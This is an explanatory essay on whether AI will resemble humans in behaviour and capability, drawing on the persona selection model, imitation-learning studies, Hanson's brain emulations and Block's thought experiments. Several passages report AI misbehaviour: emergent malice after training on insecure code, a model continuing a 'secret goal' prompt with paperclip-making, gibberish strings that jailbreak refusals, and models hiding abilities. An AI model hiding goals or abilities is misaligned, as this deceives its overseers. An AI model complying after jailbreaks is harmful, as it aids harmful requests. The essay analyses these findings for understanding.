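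| Insecure answers seen | Competent | Careless | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 1 | 14% | 70% | 16% |
| 5 | 0% | 22% | 78% |
| 10 | 0% | 1% | 99% |

The numbers are invented, but they help with an objection that a critic raised on LessWrong. He argued that most people who write insecure code are badly trained, not evil, so the persona selection model would have explained the result equally well if the trained AI had stayed friendly. In the table, this would be correct if careless and malicious programmers were equally likely to write such code, because careless ones would then stay nine times as probable however many examples were added. But if malicious programmers are even slightly more likely to write it, enough examples will outweigh any initial difference in probability. One of the post's authors replied that the training examples do look malicious, since they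 add holes for no apparent reason. The critic thought many of them looked like everyday sloppiness, and wanted predictions made in advance. He conceded that the bird names were harder to explain away.

A further experiment supports this explanation. When the requests in the training data explicitly asked for insecure code, training on the same code no longer made the model malicious. Writing the code was now following instructions, so it was no longer evidence that the character was bad.

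### Behaviour and internal representations

When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". A Claude model that ran a vending business told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and its reasoning seemed to get worse when it did. Developers have no obvious reason to train for any of this behaviour, so Marks and colleagues attribute it to the human characters that the Assistant draws on.

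Training on human data can lead models to take on characters that people invented because they are inhuman. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about not revealing its secret goal, the model continued with "making paperclips". A machine that turns the world into paperclips is a stock example in discussions of AI takeover, so the model had apparently drawn this inhuman goal from what people write about AIs.

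Studies of models' internal activity support the same conclusion. Researchers found a pattern of activity in GPT-4o that strongly controls the misbehaviour caused by training on bad answers. Strengthening it makes the model behave worse, and suppressing it makes the model behave better. The pattern is also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Another team found a direction in models' internal activity that separates the Assistant from other characters. This direction exists before post-training, when it seems to represent helpful professionals. Marks and colleagues warn that this evidence may be one-sided, because researchers may find it easier to interpret what a model learned from human text than what it learned later.

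### Mistakes unlike a person's

Models trained on human data still behave in some ways that aren't human-like. Models that can do advanced mathematics have stated that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, or miscounted the letters in "strawberry". When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned that this was true, answered that it was false, then apologised and said it was true. Certain strings of near-gibberish can make a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse.

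Marks and colleagues suggest that in these cases the model is portraying a human-like character, but badly. If a character in a novel says that water boils at 50°C, the author may not know the right temperature. Likewise, a model that can't count letters can't write a character who can. The gibberish impairs the model's portrayal of the character, much as being drunk would impair an author's writing.

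This explanation is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, since human-like behaviour supports the theory and other behaviour counts as poor execution. The explanation also matters less for the target-size argument than for the theory. If human-likeness means behaving as people do, a bizarre mistake falls outside the target whatever character the model was portraying. The persona selection model gives stronger grounds for expecting human-like intentions than human-like conduct.

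### What lies behind the character

Marks and colleagues leave open whether the model pursues any goals of its own, apart from the character's. Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a shorter announcement, lists this among the points the company is less confident about.

On one view, the network is like an operating system, and the Assistant is a person in a simulation that runs on it. Like the laws of physics, the simulation has no goals of its own. On the opposite view, the network is a "shoggoth", a tentacled monster from H. P. Lovecraft's stories, wearing the Assistant as a mask. The network has alien goals and could drop the mask in situations unlike its training.

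There are positions in between. Suppose a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play an Alice who lies, or to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, the system deceives its users even though Bob is telling the truth. Someone who understood both characters perfectly would still not understand the system, because they wouldn't know when it switches between them.

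A coin-toss experiment suggests that preferences can affect text beyond the Assistant's own lines. Researchers wrote a message in which a user tosses a coin to decide between a task Claude likes, working out a dice probability, and one it dislikes, planning to poison a city's water. The text stopped just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued it with the result that led to the dice task 88% of the time and with the other result 1% of the time. Across many versions of the test, the model before post-training typically gave each result a probability of about 50%. The model was predicting the user's words, so these were not the Assistant's choices in any ordinary sense. The network may have preferences of its own, or the Assistant's traits may affect everything the network writes.

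A simpler test provides evidence against the strong shoggoth view. When Claude Opus 4.6 receives a request for a poem about cats without the usual conversation format, it treats the request as part of a data file and continues the file. A hidden agent with its own plans would presumably show some sign of them when the assistant character is absent.

In his 2023 post *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky had already argued that the resemblance is superficial. An actress who knows you well enough can predict your mistakes and perform them on stage, but this doesn't make her as error-prone as you. Similarly, predicting human text is a different and harder task than being human, so he thought it would be surprising if a model that does it ended up thinking as people do.

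One commenter objected that human brains also constantly predict their sensory input, which is an equally open-ended task. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* similarly argues that people are predictors at the same level of description as AIs are, so the training task doesn't settle what kind of mind results. Neither side can establish from the task alone how a model thinks. If the target is defined by behaviour, a model that never stops acting like a human meets it, however the model thinks. Yudkowsky's argument bears on that target only if the model will some day face a situation in which its own way of thinking leads it to act differently from the human it is imitating.

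Another doubt is whether a human-shaped identity is stable in an AI. A person has one body and one continuous memory, while a model can hold thousands of conversations at once, forget each of them, and be copied or switched off. Few fictional characters are comfortable with such a life, and Marks and colleagues want developers to write new ones who are. Critics add that AIs tend to become what people expect them to be, whether that is an individual with lasting goals or a system whose answers change with the context. If so, a model's human-like descriptions of itself depend partly on how people question it, and may not last if people's expectations change.

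### Imitation as a ceiling

Training on human data might also keep a model's ability near the human range. In a 2025 discussion of Yudkowsky's admission that he had misjudged that range, one participant argued that imitation explains why language models reached a roughly human level so quickly and then slowed down. The internet is full of text by ordinary people, but it is hard to collect enough text by brilliant people. On this view, the slowdown reflects the supply of data and is only weak evidence of how far apart ordinary and brilliant minds are.

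Another participant replied that measured progress shows no slowdown. Since developers stopped relying mainly on bigger pretraining runs, the length of the tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a person, had grown at least as fast as before. The first participant answered that his point was different: a single training run takes a model from random output to a roughly human level within months, whereas each later gain needs new research.

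Both descriptions can be true because they cover different periods. But only the second participant's measure shows how fast the best AI is improving from year to year, and it has not levelled off at the human range. Imitation could still have a ceiling if other kinds of training now produce the gains, so the ceiling needs a separate test.

### Why prediction can demand more than writing

The argument for a ceiling assumes that a model needs no more ability than the people it learns from. Yudkowsky's post gives counterexamples, such as a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. The person who wrote "10,403 = 101 × 103" only had to multiply. A model that reads from left to right sees 10,403 first and has to factor it to predict what comes next. A computer can easily multiply primes of several hundred digits, but nobody knows a practical way to factor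 the product.

Ordinary text contains milder versions of the same problem. A scientific paper reports results that its authors learned from an experiment, but a model has to predict them from the description of the method. A writer may spend an hour on a verse that the model has to predict one word at a time, with a fixed amount of computation for each. Training therefore keeps rewarding better prediction even after a model has matched the writers' abilities.

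In the discussion under *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, several people pointed out that rewarding an ability doesn't guarantee a model will acquire it. No model will learn to factor enormous numbers by reading lists of them, and a network of practical size may stop improving long before it becomes a perfect predictor. Yudkowsky replied that he was answering a narrower claim, that AIs can't become smarter than the text they imitate. His examples refute that claim, but they give no estimate of how far beyond human ability prediction will take a real model.

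### Students that beat their teachers

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) used chess to test whether a model can outperform the people it learns from. They trained small language models on written records of games from the website Lichess, using only games by players below a certain rating. Nobody showed the models a board or told them the rules. The model trained on players rated below 1000 and the one trained on players rated below 1300 both played at about 1500. By the Elo formula, a player rated 500 points above an opponent has an expected score of about 95%.

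The improvement came from lowering a setting called temperature. The model gives every possible next move a probability, based on how often people play it. At a temperature of 1, it chooses moves at random in those proportions. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, a model at this temperature can't beat the best player it learned from. As the temperature approaches zero, it always plays the most popular move, which amounts to holding a vote among the players.

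A vote helps because weak players make different mistakes. Suppose a game depends on five positions, and in each one 60% of players find the right move while the rest split their votes among various blunders. A typical player gets all five right about 8% of the time (0.6^5 ≈ 0.08), while the vote always does. But if 60% of players make the same mistake, that mistake wins the vote. The model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them, which the researchers connect with a lack of diversity in those games.

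*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained models on text that simulated experts wrote about a fictional world. When each of 100 experts knew only 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly. About 20 experts got any given fact right, and the others' errors varied so much that usually no single wrong answer was as common.

Abreu and colleagues describe two other ways for a model to surpass its sources. It can learn each subject from the people who know it best, if experts write mostly about what they know. A chatbot can then discuss both cryptography and international law, although few people know both. It can also combine facts from different experts, even if no single expert knew them all. If one expert knows who founded a company and another knows where that person was born, the model may work out where the company's founder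 was born.

These results show that a model trained by imitation can outperform every one of its individual teachers, but not that it can exceed the human range. A chess rating of 1500 is far below a master's, and a vote among beginners is unlikely to find a move that no beginner considers. Learning from many specialists changes the ability profile more, because it can bring a model near expert level in more subjects than any person could study.

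In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had AI and professionally trained writers produce passages of up to 450 words in the style of well-known authors such as Margaret Atwood and Han Kang. When the AI was given only instructions and examples, readers with graduate training in creative writing strongly preferred the human passages. After the researchers trained ChatGPT further on the complete works of individual authors, the same readers chose the AI's passage 74% of the time for faithfulness to the author's style and 58% of the time for quality. The study compared AI with human imitators, so it doesn't show that AI writes better than the original authors.

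The extra training also made the text look more human. A commercial detector flagged 97% of the passages as machine-written before the training and 3% afterwards. Training on more human data of the right kind made the system behave more like people and surpass many of them in ability.

### Learning from results

Reinforcement learning doesn't need human examples. Silver and Sutton (2025) argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that imitation can bring AI to a competent human level in many fields but probably not far past it, because new theorems and inventions are not in the data. Their main example is AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's mathematics program. It started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated a hundred million more, which a computer could check.

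What a program can learn depends on where its reward comes from. If a person rates a cake recipe by reading it, the program can't learn to prefer a recipe whose merits the person fails to see. It can learn to prefer that recipe if people bake the cake and say how it tastes. Silver and Sutton expect rewards based on outcomes, such as exam results or the measured strength of a new material, to remove the limit that human judgement imposes.

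They also expect AI reasoning to become less human. An AI that had learned to reason from people 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events as the work of spirits, and only contact with the world could have corrected it. They doubt that human language is the most efficient medium for thought, and think AIs could learn more efficient ones by trial and error.

Some evidence of this comes from models' written reasoning. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that R1-Zero, a model it had trained to reason by reinforcement learning without human worked examples, produced reasoning that mixed languages and was hard to read. In training a successor, it added a reward for keeping to one language, which made the reasoning more readable but slightly less effective. Apollo Research and OpenAI later published reasoning by OpenAI's o3 that used words such as "watchers" and "disclaim" in ways that were hard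 to interpret. But most published reasoning is still recognisable English or Chinese, and these cases concern how models work through a problem, which may differ from how they treat people.

In Go, learning from the results of its own games, rather than from human games, made a program's play only slightly less human. AlphaGo Zero's network predicted professionals' moves almost as well as a network trained on human games, although AlphaGo Zero was a far stronger player.

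For language models, much depends on whether post-training teaches new abilities or draws out existing ones. Marks and colleagues cite evidence for each. Models struggle to learn ciphers that are rare in their pretraining data, which suggests that they mostly reuse abilities they already have. However, small models trained on hard chess puzzles seem to acquire new ones. Marks and colleagues expect models to reuse human-like characters as long as this is an easy way to earn reward, much as wings and flippers evolved from the same forelimb bones. They expect this to become less certain if developers use far more reinforcement learning, or train AIs on tasks unlike anything people do, such as running hundreds of factories directly from sensor readings. Their impression from working with the models, rather than from any measurement, is that the persona selection model did not become a worse guide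 during 2025, when post-training grew a great deal.

*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts the persona selection model for current AI but argues that it will fail for artificial superintelligence (ASI). In its example, a robot wants to make coffee and a baby is in the way. A kind character makes the robot less likely to think of kicking the baby aside, and less likely to choose that plan if it does. Reinforcement learning changes both how the robot generates plans and how it chooses between them. Human writing contains no real superintelligence for a model to copy, so the character would have to grow into one through training on tasks such as programming and mathematics problems. People form their values in a very different way, so the essay concludes that the resulting ASI would not share the values people would reach if they grew wiser.

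A commenter replied that people who made themselves superintelligent would have no example to follow either. Another expected a model to keep the traits its developers reinforced along the way, because it wouldn't suddenly start playing a different character when it became superintelligent. Neither reply rules out gradual change. For example, a model might keep calling itself honest while training slowly changes what it counts as a lie.

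### Models that resemble one another

Even if AI systems drift away from people, they may still resemble one another. Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed in 2024 that different networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they improve, and called this the Platonic representation hypothesis. Using captioned pictures, they compared which pictures an image model treats as similar with which captions a language model treats as similar. Better language models agreed more closely with the image models, even though the language models had learned only from text. The agreement was still modest, reaching about 0.16 on a scale where 1 means that both models pick out exactly the same items as most similar.

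Later tests partly support the hypothesis. In 2025 Rishi Jha and colleagues translated one text model's internal codes into another's without any matched examples, which would be very hard if the two had nothing in common. But in 2026 Fabian Gröger and colleagues found that some measures of similarity rise with network size, regardless of what the networks have learned. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in the models' overall structure disappeared, though different models still tended to place the same items close together.

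Models also often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg (2025) studied more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each question had three wrong options and the models chose among them at random, they would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but the more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across different companies and designs.

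None of this shows that the models are close to people. The same pictures tend to be hard for different image-recognition networks, for example, but they are often not the pictures that people find hard. If models converge because they all learn from human writing, they will probably be close to us. But if they converge because they all have to predict the same physical world, they will share with us whatever that task requires and may have none of our other habits.

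Clustering changes how much one can learn from the number of AI systems. Suppose ten companies each build a model with a 20% chance of being human-like. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one model is human-like is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. If all ten models turn out alike, the chance is still 20%.

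## Whether to judge the target by behaviour, capability or both

Anyone who asks whether AI will be comparable to human beings has to decide whether "comparable" means ability within the human range, human-like behaviour, or both, because a system can have one without the other.

### How the targets overlap

If behaviour includes performance on every task, a system that behaves exactly like a particular person gets the same exam results, loses the same chess games and takes as long over a tax return. Its performance is therefore within the human range. This puts the behavioural target inside the capability target, at least if we measure capability by performance. The capability target also includes systems that perform at human level without behaving like any person.

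This holds only for exact matches. With a tolerance of 5%, a system could match a person in nineteen situations out of twenty and prove a famous conjecture in the twentieth. It would count as human-like despite having ability far above the human range. If behaviour means only manner, such as tone, tastes and typical choices, neither the behaviour target nor the capability target contains the other.

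Performance can also understate capability. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block distinguishes dispositions from capacities. A disposition is roughly a list of the responses a system gives to each input, while a capacity is a list of the responses it would give if it were also in a suitable internal state, such as wanting to do well. An intelligent being who perfectly feigns stupidity is disposed to give stupid answers but still has the capacity to give clever ones.

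A language model could behave like an ordinary person in every conversation and still be able to do far more after a little extra training. A large prize might reveal what a person can do, but perhaps no prize or question will reveal an ability that developers have trained a model to hide. So even a system that perfectly matches human behaviour is inside the capability target only if it has no abilities beyond those it shows.

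### The chance of hitting both

Requiring both properties cannot enlarge the target, because every system that has both already has each of them. The probability is

$$P(\text{both}) = P(\text{capability}) \times P(\text{behaviour given capability})$$

Suppose a future AI has a 30% chance of human-level ability and a 10% chance of human-like behaviour. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 3%. If they are linked, the chance of both can be anything from 0 to 10%.

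| Share of human-level AIs that are human-like | Share of other AIs that are human-like | Chance of both | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14% | 0% | 40% |
| 10% | 10% | 3% | 37% |
| 20% | 6% | 6% | 34% |
| 33% | 0% | 10% | 30% |

The last column matters because "AI will not be comparable to us" could mean that AI misses at least one target or that it misses both. The first has a 90% to 100% chance in this example, but the second has only a 60% to 70% chance.

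Training on human text gives a model human habits along with many of the writers' abilities, which is one reason to expect a positive link between human-like behaviour and human-level capability. If AI resembles people mainly while it depends on imitating them, and becomes less like them as reinforcement learning makes it more capable, then most human-like AIs will also be roughly human-level. The chance of both will then be close to 10%, and multiplying 30% by 10% will underestimate it by a factor of about three.

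The result also depends on whether the capability target has an upper limit. If "human-level" means at least as capable as a human, the probability of meeting that target might be 95% instead of 30%. The probability of meeting both the capability and behaviour targets is then between 5% and 10%, however the two are linked, and depends mostly on behaviour.

### Four hard cases

**A fast brain emulation.** Robin Hanson, the economist who debated Yudkowsky, has written at length about brain emulations, or "ems", computer models of particular human brains. In Scientific American's *When Simulations Replace Reality*, he compares making an em to moving old software to a new computer by having the new machine imitate the old one, which nobody has to understand the software to do. The method would need cheap computers, very detailed brain scans, and a model of how each kind of brain cell processes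 signals.

In Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016), an em has the same mental habits and style as the person it copies. Hanson calls an em that runs at a thousand times human speed a kilo-em. It does about 2.7 years of thinking in a day, and has fifty hours to think in three minutes on a chess clock. It is exactly as able as the original person when timed by its own clock, but far above the human range at any work that mostly takes time when timed by an outside clock.

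A kilo-em's behaviour also depends on its speed. If you take ten seconds to answer it, it waits for what feels like nearly three hours. It would be more at ease with others of its own speed, though Hanson calculates that they would have to be within 15 kilometres of each other to meet comfortably in virtual reality. Even at the speed of light, a signal takes a ten-thousandth of a second to travel that distance and back, which a kilo-em experiences as a tenth of a second.

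A mind might do as well as an ordinary graduate on every test but care only about scientific progress. *Seek Peace, Not Values*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who argues that if a more powerful system of this kind were neutral about human existence, we could not expect to survive in the long run.

The graduate-level version meets the capability definition. Whether it behaves like a person depends on the situations in the test. In an exam, it may be indistinguishable from a student. It would always choose another experiment over a holiday, as some scientists would. The difference might appear only if testers asked whether it would close a hospital to free up electricity for a laboratory.

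Block imagines a machine that converses using a lookup table. Its programmers have written down every conversation that people could type in an hour in which one party always replies sensibly. To keep the replies consistent, they might write whatever Block's Aunt Bertha would say. After each message from a judge, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with the exchange so far, picks one at random and types its next line. The machine always has a sensible reply, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply in advance. He compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other.

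Nobody could build the full table. By Block's figures, there are perhaps 10^15 meaningful twenty-word sentences and an hour's conversation contains about a hundred sentences, so there are 10^1,500 possible conversations. He suggests saving space with a tree that stores only one reply to each thing the judge might say. But each new sentence from the judge multiplies the number of branches by 10^15. By the judge's sixth sentence, the tree would need 10^90 branches, more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

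Block answers that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence, and a definition must also work for imaginary cases. But a forecast concerns systems that people might build, so the full table should get practically no weight.

For its hour of conversation, the machine meets both the behavioural definition and the capability definition, so requiring both does not exclude it. Excluding it requires a further condition about how a system works inside, but that condition need not demand human-like inner workings. Block also imagines Martians who behave just as we do but whose minds work differently, and says that denying their intelligence would be crude chauvinism. He rules out only certain kinds of process, such as looking up every reply. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's use of language, not its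 inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence.

**A chatbot that knows too much.** The last system talks like a friend but knows more than any person, so it is outside the box of systems whose abilities all lie within the human range. It could also fail to be at least human in every ability, for instance if it can't remember last week's conversation. If behaviour includes performance, a judge can distinguish it from a person by asking expert questions in twenty fields. If it pretends not to know most of the answers, it behaves like an ordinary person again, but its capability is unchanged.

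| System | Ability within the human range | Human-like behaviour | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulation at 1,000 times human speed | Only by its own clock | Only by its own clock | Only by its own clock |
| Human scores, alien motives | Yes | Not when motives affect the choice | No |
| Lookup table | In conversation, for an hour | In conversation, for an hour | In conversation, for an hour |
| Chatbot that knows too much | No | In manner | No |

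### AI labour

Someone who needs a contract translated cares mainly about quality, price and delivery date. It is therefore natural to define the target by capability when asking how long AI labour will stay comparable to human labour. Hanson does this in an Overcoming Bias post about how different AGI software will be, where he defines near-human-level AGI as software with near-human competence at almost all the mental tasks that matter to an economy. His definition leaves out humour, tastes and motives.

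In that post, Hanson asks whether people will invent AGI differently from other software, not whether it will think differently from people. Most software improves through many small innovations that teams share. Yudkowsky expects that a small team could find something far more general and get well ahead of everyone else. Hanson asks for statistics on AI projects that break the usual pattern. In a conversation published by Open Philanthropy (2016), a funder of AI research, he added that the brain seems to have many different modules, so improving one adds little to the whole. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) counted that program as evidence for his own view because it was stronger than earlier versions despite a simpler design. Either could be right whether or not the first AGI behaves like a person.

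Hanson's views on how long human-like minds will keep their jobs are more relevant here. In another Overcoming Bias post, he argues that an old technology survives when the new one's advantage varies widely between uses. People still walk, for example, although cars are faster. Mental work, people and programs all vary greatly, which suggests that computers will take over mental work gradually. But human minds are stuck in brains, which hardly improve, while computer hardware improves quickly, so people could still lose most of their jobs fast. Ems would run on the same hardware as other software, and he expected them to win back many of those jobs.

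Hanson assumed in the book that other AI would be less than halfway to human-level ability when ems arrived. That order now looks wrong, since language models already carry out research tasks that would take a skilled person days, while nobody has emulated a human brain. But his point about varied work doesn't depend on ems, and also applies to competition between people and language models.

Hanson also asked his Twitter followers in 2017 which kind of software would dominate the distant future (*Can Human-Like Software Win?*). Only a quarter expected software like that in our brains to lose badly to familiar kinds of software on equal hardware, while more expected it to lose to entirely new kinds. This surprised Hanson, because the usual complaints about human minds, such as bias and unreliable memory, should count just as much in a contest with familiar software. He concluded that people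 were relying on a general belief that the space of possible software is huge.

That is a target-size argument about which software will win. A huge space makes it plausible that something better than a human mind exists, but it is no reason to think anyone will find it soon. Hanson himself expects human-like software to change a lot over time, and thinks it is at least as likely as its known competitors to have successful descendants.

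One difficulty with using capability alone is that it ignores cost. Hanson expects the cost of running an em to rise in proportion to its speed, so a kilo-em would be better at meeting deadlines but would cost about as much per task as an em at human speed. A test of raw ability could therefore rank the kilo-em far above human workers even if it charged the same as they did for each job.

The other difficulty is that a worker's manner is part of some jobs. A commenter on Hanson's post imagined an em on a telephone help line with its concern for status removed, so that customers could swear at it all day without offending it. In that job, a human trait makes the worker less useful. But human traits may be much of what is needed to comfort a hospital patient. Capability remains the right definition as long as the list of abilities includes whatever employers pay for, such as comforting a patient.

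### Imagining a person to predict an AI

Ethan Mollick, who studies how people use AI at work, advised in 2024 treating an AI as "an alien person" rather than as a machine that people built, though he called the analogy imperfect (quoted in Willison 2025). Whether the analogy helps depends on the AI's behaviour. If an AI chooses as a person would, we can predict its choices by imagining a person, whatever its test scores. This would also work for Block's Martians, even though their inner workings are unfamiliar.

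However, we can observe behaviour only in situations that have already occurred, and two systems that behaved alike in all of them may differ in the next one. So a forecaster also wants an explanation of why a system behaves as it does, such as the persona selection model, before relying on the resemblance in a new situation.

An AI agent that is easy to predict when it talks to its owner might be hard to predict among thousands of other agents. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 443*, expects people to send AI agents into online discussions as their emissaries. He worries about whether the agents will remain loyal, given "the alien conversations they will be having with their true peers".

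Superhuman ability also limits how much of an AI's behaviour you can predict, even if the AI has exactly the goals a person would have. You can predict that a much stronger Go player will try to win, and probably that it will win, but you can't predict most of its moves. If you could predict them all, you could play just as well yourself.

### A society of AIs

We need both definitions to ask whether a society of AIs would resemble ours. Capability affects who can do which work, and behaviour affects whether members trade, marry, vote or fight. Hanson's book is a useful test case because his ems begin as copies of people.

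In Hanson's scenario, an employer can train one em and copy it a million times. Competition between copies pushes nearly all wages down to within about a factor of four of the cost of running an em, and most wages go to copies of the thousand most productive people. The economy may double every few weeks. Most ems are created for a short task and then deleted. Copies of the same person form a "clan" and trust it more than we trust our families. Ems still have friendships, love affairs and religions. Hanson expects their lives to differ from ours about as much as ours differ from our farming and foraging ancestors' lives.

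Measured in subjective time, individual ems (emulations of human brains) meet both the behaviour and capability definitions of human-like AI about as well as any machine could. Their society is still strange because, unlike people, they can copy themselves, change speed and restore backups. Meeting both definitions therefore isn't enough to produce a society like ours, and a forecaster also has to consider the members' circumstances.

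If most ems are copies of a thousand selected people, the population may be very unlike humanity, even if each em behaves exactly like its original. Hanson thinks ems would be about as elite as billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medallists. In *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, a post on his blog Bet On It, the economist Bryan Caplan expects people to choose robot-like humans to copy. He predicts that ems will differ only modestly from other general AI, and complains that Hanson treats them as no less human than we are.

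The commenter who imagined the help-line em thought employers would go further and remove whatever a job didn't need, such as a programmer's sex drive or wish for glory. The book assumes that people will still understand brains too poorly to make more than limited adjustments. If so, employers couldn't make most of the commenter's redesigns, but Caplan's objection would still apply, since they can pick unusual people without understanding how their brains work.

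Other kinds of AI may also inherit human traits. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), Hanson calls humans "just one kind of mind, out of a vast space of possible minds". Yet he doesn't conclude that AI will start far from us. He expects developers to give AIs a taste for laughter, love, art, markets and law, because they want AIs that can share our world. Those AIs would pass such traits on to the AIs they build. But he expects later generations to spread through the space of possible minds, so the resemblance might not last.

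Hanson also doubts that AIs need human values for people to live well among them. *Seek Peace, Not Values* points out that people already use trade, contracts and treaties to keep the peace with foreigners who think differently. This requires each side to be able to translate the other's language and know what behaviour to expect. An older post on Overcoming Bias compares choosing robots to choosing a country to live in. While robots are not vastly more capable than people, he would want them to be productive, law-abiding partners. Once robots are vastly more capable, people would be more like retirees abroad, who need their hosts to respect their savings. He thinks people will be safest if robots use the same law with each other as with people.

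Critics have raised several objections to this. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, a post on LessWrong, argues that an AI that wants what you want would be far better than one you have to trade with. Commenters on Hanson's post asked what law could do about robots that want to turn everything into paperclips, or about one machine that seizes all the power. Another commenter wrote that if people can build robots to value obeying the law, they can presumably give them other values too.

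Hanson's argument shows that a peaceful society doesn't require its members to be alike. It is weaker when one side is so much more capable that it doesn't need to trade with the other or fear its courts. His example of horses after cars arrived is not reassuring, since most of them, as he puts it, could not afford subsistence wages. He relies on people having savings and secure property, which horses lacked. So for peace between people and AIs, as opposed to peace within a society like ours, the gap in capability may matter more than differences in manner or taste.

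### Arguments that change targets

A low chance that an AI will behave like a person doesn't imply a low chance that it will have human-level ability. Suppose the chance of human-like behaviour is one in a million. If every human-like AI is also human-level, the chance of human-level ability is at least one in a million, but it could be 30% or 90%. A research proposal by Hanson, which Open Philanthropy published, lists three ways in which AI might first reach human-level abilities: brain emulations, a steady accumulation of software tools, or a breakthrough in the design of minds. Only emulations would be human-like by construction.

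It is sometimes valid to argue from capability to behaviour. If behaviour includes performance on every task, an AI that will probably miss the human range of capability will probably also fail to behave exactly like a person. But we can't infer its motives from this, since a kilo-em that outperforms everyone on timed tasks may still love the children of the person it was copied from.

Distances between designs, such as those on Yudkowsky's chart of the village idiot and Einstein, cause similar confusion. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014) accepts that small changes in brain design may separate a chimpanzee from a human, but points out that they produce huge differences in behaviour.

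People also infer a system's ability from its manner. Block recounts that Weizenbaum's secretary asked Weizenbaum to leave the room so that she could talk to ELIZA in private, although the program was only about two hundred lines long.
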